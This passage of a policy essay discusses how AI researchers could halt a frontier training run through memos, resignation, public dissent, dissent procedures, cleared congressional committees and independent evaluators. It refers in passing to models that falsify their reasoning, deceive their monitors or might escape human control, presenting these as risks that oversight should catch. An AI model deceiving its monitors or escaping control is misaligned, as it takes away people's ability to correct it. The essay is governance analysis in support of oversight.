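### A single state-owned secret project

In a state-owned project, a researcher's complaint would go to the project's director, the head of the agency, the White House staff and finally the president. Any of them could reject it, and those below the president could fail to pass it on, as Groves did with Szilard's petition. They would have no investors demanding a product, but worry about China might still make them hurry.

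The researchers could not lawfully strike if they were federal employees. They could resign individually, but fewer probably would, because no other American employer would be building frontier models. If 15 left instead of 50, the delay would be about 0.6 months.

Researchers on a single project could say no more in public than those at the classified company. Their account would also be harder to confirm, because there would be no competing laboratory at home whose staff might have seen the same fault in their own model. Congress would still vote on the project's budget, though most members might not know what they were paying for.

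### Rating memos, exit and public dissent

The ratings below are judgements, not measurements. "Low" means fewer than one attempt in ten would stop the training, "medium" means between one and four in ten, and "high" means more than four in ten.

| Means | Private, with military contracts | Private, classified | State-owned and secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memos | Medium: one executive can agree, and companies have paused training before | Low: the executive and the sponsoring agency must both agree | Low: several officials can block the memo before it reaches the president |
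| Exit | Medium: rivals would hire the leavers and gain what the company lost | Medium: cleared replacements are scarce, but leavers can't explain themselves | Low: leavers have no similar job to go to, so few would leave |
| Public dissent | Medium: staff can describe the fault, and investors and legislators can react | Low: staff can't publish the evidence | Low: staff can't publish the evidence, and no rival's staff could support them |

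The medium rating for memos may be too high, because although OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training in 2026, their executives may have had their own reasons. Amodei writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Amodei has to believe this, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. A memo about a fault the company can repair is therefore probably easier for him to accept than one saying that nobody knows how to make such models safe, since accepting the latter would mean giving up the premise of the company.

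Public dissent at a private company barely earns its medium rating. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks Coxon's resignation and the Hugging Face hacks did more than anything else to build support in Congress for action on AI. Investors may react faster than Congress. IBTimes UK notes that Anthropic's shares fell below their initial offering price for the first time on the day Axios reported the staff's warnings, though that may be a coincidence. But Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) points out that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei first asked for oversight. If Amodei couldn't get a law in that time, 50 of his employees would be unlikely to get one before a training run ended.

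### If the leader listens, or AI does most of the research

A memo stops the training only if it reaches the people who can stop it and they agree. Suppose each person on the way passes it on 70 percent of the time, a sceptical leader agrees 20 percent of the time, and a receptive one agrees 60 percent of the time. These numbers are invented, and keeping them the same everywhere shows the effect of the structure alone.

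| Arrangement | Who passes it on | Who must agree | Sceptical leaders | Receptive leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private, with military contracts | One manager | Chief executive | 14% (medium) | 42% (high) |
| Private, classified | One manager | Chief executive and an agency official | 3% (low) | 25% (medium) |
| State-owned and secret | Three officials | President | 7% (low) | 21% (medium) |

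Receptive leaders raise the rating of memos in all three arrangements, but not necessarily by more in the state-owned project. Evangelista argues that a centralized state moves quickly once its leader is persuaded, but memos have to reach the leader first. If they go through three officials in turn, and each passes on 70 percent of them, only about a third arrive. Velikhov could avoid this problem because he knew Gorbachev personally, but few AI researchers know the president.

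The other ratings would barely change. Fewer people would need to resign. Public dissent would still be rated low in the secret arrangements, because a receptive leader could already see better evidence than the staff were allowed to publish.

Heavy automation mainly weakens exit. If only 20 percent of the research requires people, losing 50 researchers delays the private laboratory by about 0.4 months and the classified one by about 0.5. The rating for exit therefore falls to low in both, and stays low in the state-owned project. Memos keep their ratings, although a memo from the few people who check the AI's work might have more influence than one from anyone else. Public dissent depends more on what people know than on how much work they do, so its rating would stay at medium in the private laboratory as long as some staff still saw the test results.

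Wiblin says evidence is growing that companies could fully automate AI research as early as 2027. If so, during the term of the Congress that meets in January 2027, researchers could lose most of the leverage they get from being able to leave.

### The case for leaving the decision to elected officials

The 50 researchers may be wrong about the model, and nobody elected them. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), the political scientist Robert Dahl argued against rule by experts, which he called "guardianship". He held that decisions about such weapons are partly technical and partly moral, and that experts have no special competence in the moral part. The researchers know better than any senator whether their model's stated reasoning is deceptive, but that gives them no better claim to decide whether the country should accept that risk or let China get ahead.

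Peter Feaver, who studies civil-military relations, says that civilians have a "right to be wrong". Officers should give honest advice and then obey, because officers who disobey whenever they think the president is mistaken are in effect governing. AI researchers would be even less suited than generals to overrule civilian leaders, because there are few of them, many own shares in the companies, and they disagree about whether the problem can be fixed.

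This is a good argument against giving researchers a permanent veto, but a much weaker one for keeping them quiet. Officials can't exercise judgement about a danger that nobody has told them about, and in a secret project a director whom no voter has heard of might actually make the decision. Private control has a similar weakness. No one elected Amodei or Altman, and Ackerman objects to leaving AI "in the hands of oligarchs".

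Public opinion also makes it hard to dismiss the 50 as an elite imposing its fears on everyone else. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80 percent of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. The poll didn't measure support for a particular training run, but the last presidential election didn't either.

Feaver's principle is hardest to defend when voters can't correct the mistake. If the model might escape human control, the next election could come too late. But the same is true of nuclear war, and few people would let a general veto the president's decisions about that. It would be better to let researchers force a hearing and perhaps a short delay, then let an elected official overrule them in writing.

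### Agreeing on safeguards before the transfer

Researchers who wanted such rules would need a way to negotiate for them as a group. Brookings suggests a staff representative on the board or works councils, which are formal bodies through which employees advise management. Either could collect researchers' demands before a takeover.

But a promise from a company might not bind a government that replaced it, and a president can cancel an executive order. So Congress would have to put the rules in a law. Wiblin sees signs that two-thirds of each house, enough to override a veto, might support whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reports and "kill switches" for AI.

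### A recorded right of technical dissent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian reactors, lets employees file a "differing professional opinion" when they disagree with a safety decision. A small panel, including someone from a list the employee suggests, reviews it, and a senior official must answer in writing. The employee can appeal. In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the Commission's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued that its reactors should shut down until the owner showed they could withstand nearby earthquake faults. The Commission rejected his argument in 2014 and the reactors kept running, but he got a detailed answer that outsiders could later examine.

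For a state-owned AI project, the most useful addition would be a guarantee that researchers' messages reach the president. In the example above, that would raise the chance of success from 7 to 20 percent with a sceptical president, and from 21 to 60 percent with a receptive one.

Managers could evade the procedure by calling a technical objection a policy dispute, or by delaying their answer until the training was over. The law would need to require an answer within days, and it could also let the panel decide which objections are technical.

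Security officers might object that a file describing how a model deceives its monitors would be very useful to a spy. But the project has to record the same faults to repair them, and it could keep the dissent in the same secure system. The extra risk from spying would be small compared with the risk of a president not knowing about the faults.

### Legislators with clearances

From 1946 to 1977 Congress had a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house and a staff that could handle nuclear secrets. The law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". An equivalent committee for AI could receive every technical dissent at the same time as the president and question researchers without their managers present.

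Lau and colleagues report that Senator Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee on AI, but on 1 December he lost the Democratic leadership election to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't taken a position. In the House, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special AI panel because it would reduce their authority.

Access to legislators doesn't necessarily favour caution. In October 1949 the physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez lobbied members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy for the hydrogen bomb, and the committee's chairman became one of the bomb's strongest supporters. In November 1953 William Borden, until recently the committee's staff director, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent, which led to the suspension of Oppenheimer's clearance. A committee for AI would need members chosen by both parties, and a rule against members passing a researcher's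 testimony to security officials merely because they disliked it.

Legislators also leak. On 1 November 1949 Senator Edwin Johnson, a member of the Joint Committee, revealed on television that American scientists were trying to build a "superbomb", though he didn't say how to build it. Without leaks of that kind, most Americans would have known nothing about the decision until Truman announced it. A project could reduce the risk of leaks by letting legislators read the evidence only in a secure room and leaving out technical details they didn't need.

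### Evaluators who can stop a run

At American military launch sites, a safety officer who does not work for the rocket's owner has long been able to destroy a rocket in flight if it heads towards people. The officer follows limits that everyone agreed to before launch, so he or she doesn't have to persuade anyone during the flight. Evaluators could enforce similar limits on a training run. For example, if the model falsified its reasoning in more than a set share of tests, they could stop the training for 14 days. Training would then resume unless a court or the president extended the stop. The president could also end the stop early by signing an order and sending a copy to the congressional committee.

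A 14-day stop would lengthen a four-month training run by about 12 percent. If the alarm were false, the delay would be a nuisance, but the laboratory could save the model and resume from the same point.

Current American proposals stop well short of this:

- The White House accord provides for auditors, but they have no government appointment and no common method of testing.
- Anthropic's draft bill would let federal judges in Washington, D.C., halt a model's release or operation at the Commerce Department's request. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, there must be an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Lying about its reasoning might not be enough.
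- Representative Josh Gottheimer's bill would require the National Security Agency to review models before deployment. It allows 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the developer could go ahead if the government missed the deadline.

As reported, both bills concern models that someone wants to release or use, but the 50 researchers want to stop one that is still in training. A secret project might also avoid rules about "release" by keeping its best model inside the government. Ya Libnan reports that Amodei has gone further than his company's bill and suggested that the government should have authority to block training.

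Outside testing organizations now lack the clearances to replace government reviews, as Gottheimer argues, but the government can grant them. Since 1988 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal agency, has sent cleared specialists to the plants where the Energy Department handles nuclear weapons. The Board can't order a plant to close, but the energy secretary must reply publicly to its recommendations.

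The Board's history also shows how a government can undermine evaluators. In 2018 the Energy Department issued an order restricting the Board's access to information and staff, and Congress had to strengthen the Board's legal right of access the next year. A president could also leave the Board's seats empty. An AI law could guard against both problems by stopping the run automatically if evaluators lost access or their posts were all vacant. Someone other than the laboratory should also pay the evaluators' salaries, which Anthropic's draft reportedly might not require.

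### Appeals against losing a clearance

In 1953 the Navy revoked the clearance of William Greene, an engineer and manager at a defence contractor, relying on informants he could not question. He lost his job. In 1959 the Supreme Court ruled that neither Congress nor the president had authorized such a procedure. The next year President Eisenhower signed an order giving contractors' employees written reasons, a hearing and, usually, the chance to question witnesses. Administrative judges at the Defense Department still hear these cases.

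An AI project could adopt the same procedure, but it has gaps. A department head can set aside the normal process on national security grounds. A manager could also remove a researcher's access to one compartment without revoking their clearance, which might leave nothing to appeal against. In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of more than a dozen people, including political opponents, without hearings. One of them, the lawyer Mark Zaid, sued, and a federal judge blocked the revocation of his clearance that December. Most researchers would not have the money or the legal knowledge to sue.

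Officials could reasonably refuse to let a suspected spy keep reading secrets during an appeal. They could suspend the person's access but keep paying them until a judge outside the project ruled. If the project removed a researcher from a compartment, it could be required to show that it had begun the process before the researcher filed a dissent, or that it had independent evidence of a security problem.

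An appeal would mainly make colleagues less afraid to sign the next memo. It wouldn't help stop the current training run, since a researcher who won after six months might return to find the model finished.

### A protected right to resign

American employees can generally quit, because the Constitution forbids forced labour. Researchers in a state project would also need protections that let them refuse a task without losing their job, and leave without losing their savings or career.

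Medicine has a rule of the first kind. Since 1973, federal law has barred many hospitals that receive federal money from punishing staff who refuse on grounds of conscience to take part in abortions. In 2009 a New York nurse, Catherina Cenzon-DeCarlo, sued her hospital, saying it had forced her to assist in an abortion. A federal appeals court ruled the next year that the law didn't allow her to sue. A law for AI researchers should let them go to court themselves, because a right like this is worth little if the employee can't enforce it.

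The law could protect people who leave by preserving pay and shares they had already earned and by setting a short deadline for reviewing what they wanted to publish. It could also guarantee their right to work on AI elsewhere as long as they kept specific secrets, since a broad ban on using anything they had learned would in effect bar them from the field.

The government might avoid all this by bringing researchers into the military. In June 2025 four technology executives, including OpenAI's chief product officer, became Army reserve officers. Members of the armed forces can't simply quit, and after 2001 the Pentagon kept tens of thousands of soldiers beyond the end of their contracts. Service members can apply for discharge as conscientious objectors, but only if they object to all war, so a researcher who objected to one model would not qualify. To prevent this, the law could require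 the project to employ its researchers as civilians.

Security officials would worry most about what departing researchers know. Lifelong secrecy duties already cover this knowledge, and the project could move people to less sensitive work for a few months before they left. Keeping researchers against their will also has risks. Pasechnik, who had no lawful way to leave Biopreparat and speak freely, took its secrets to the British.
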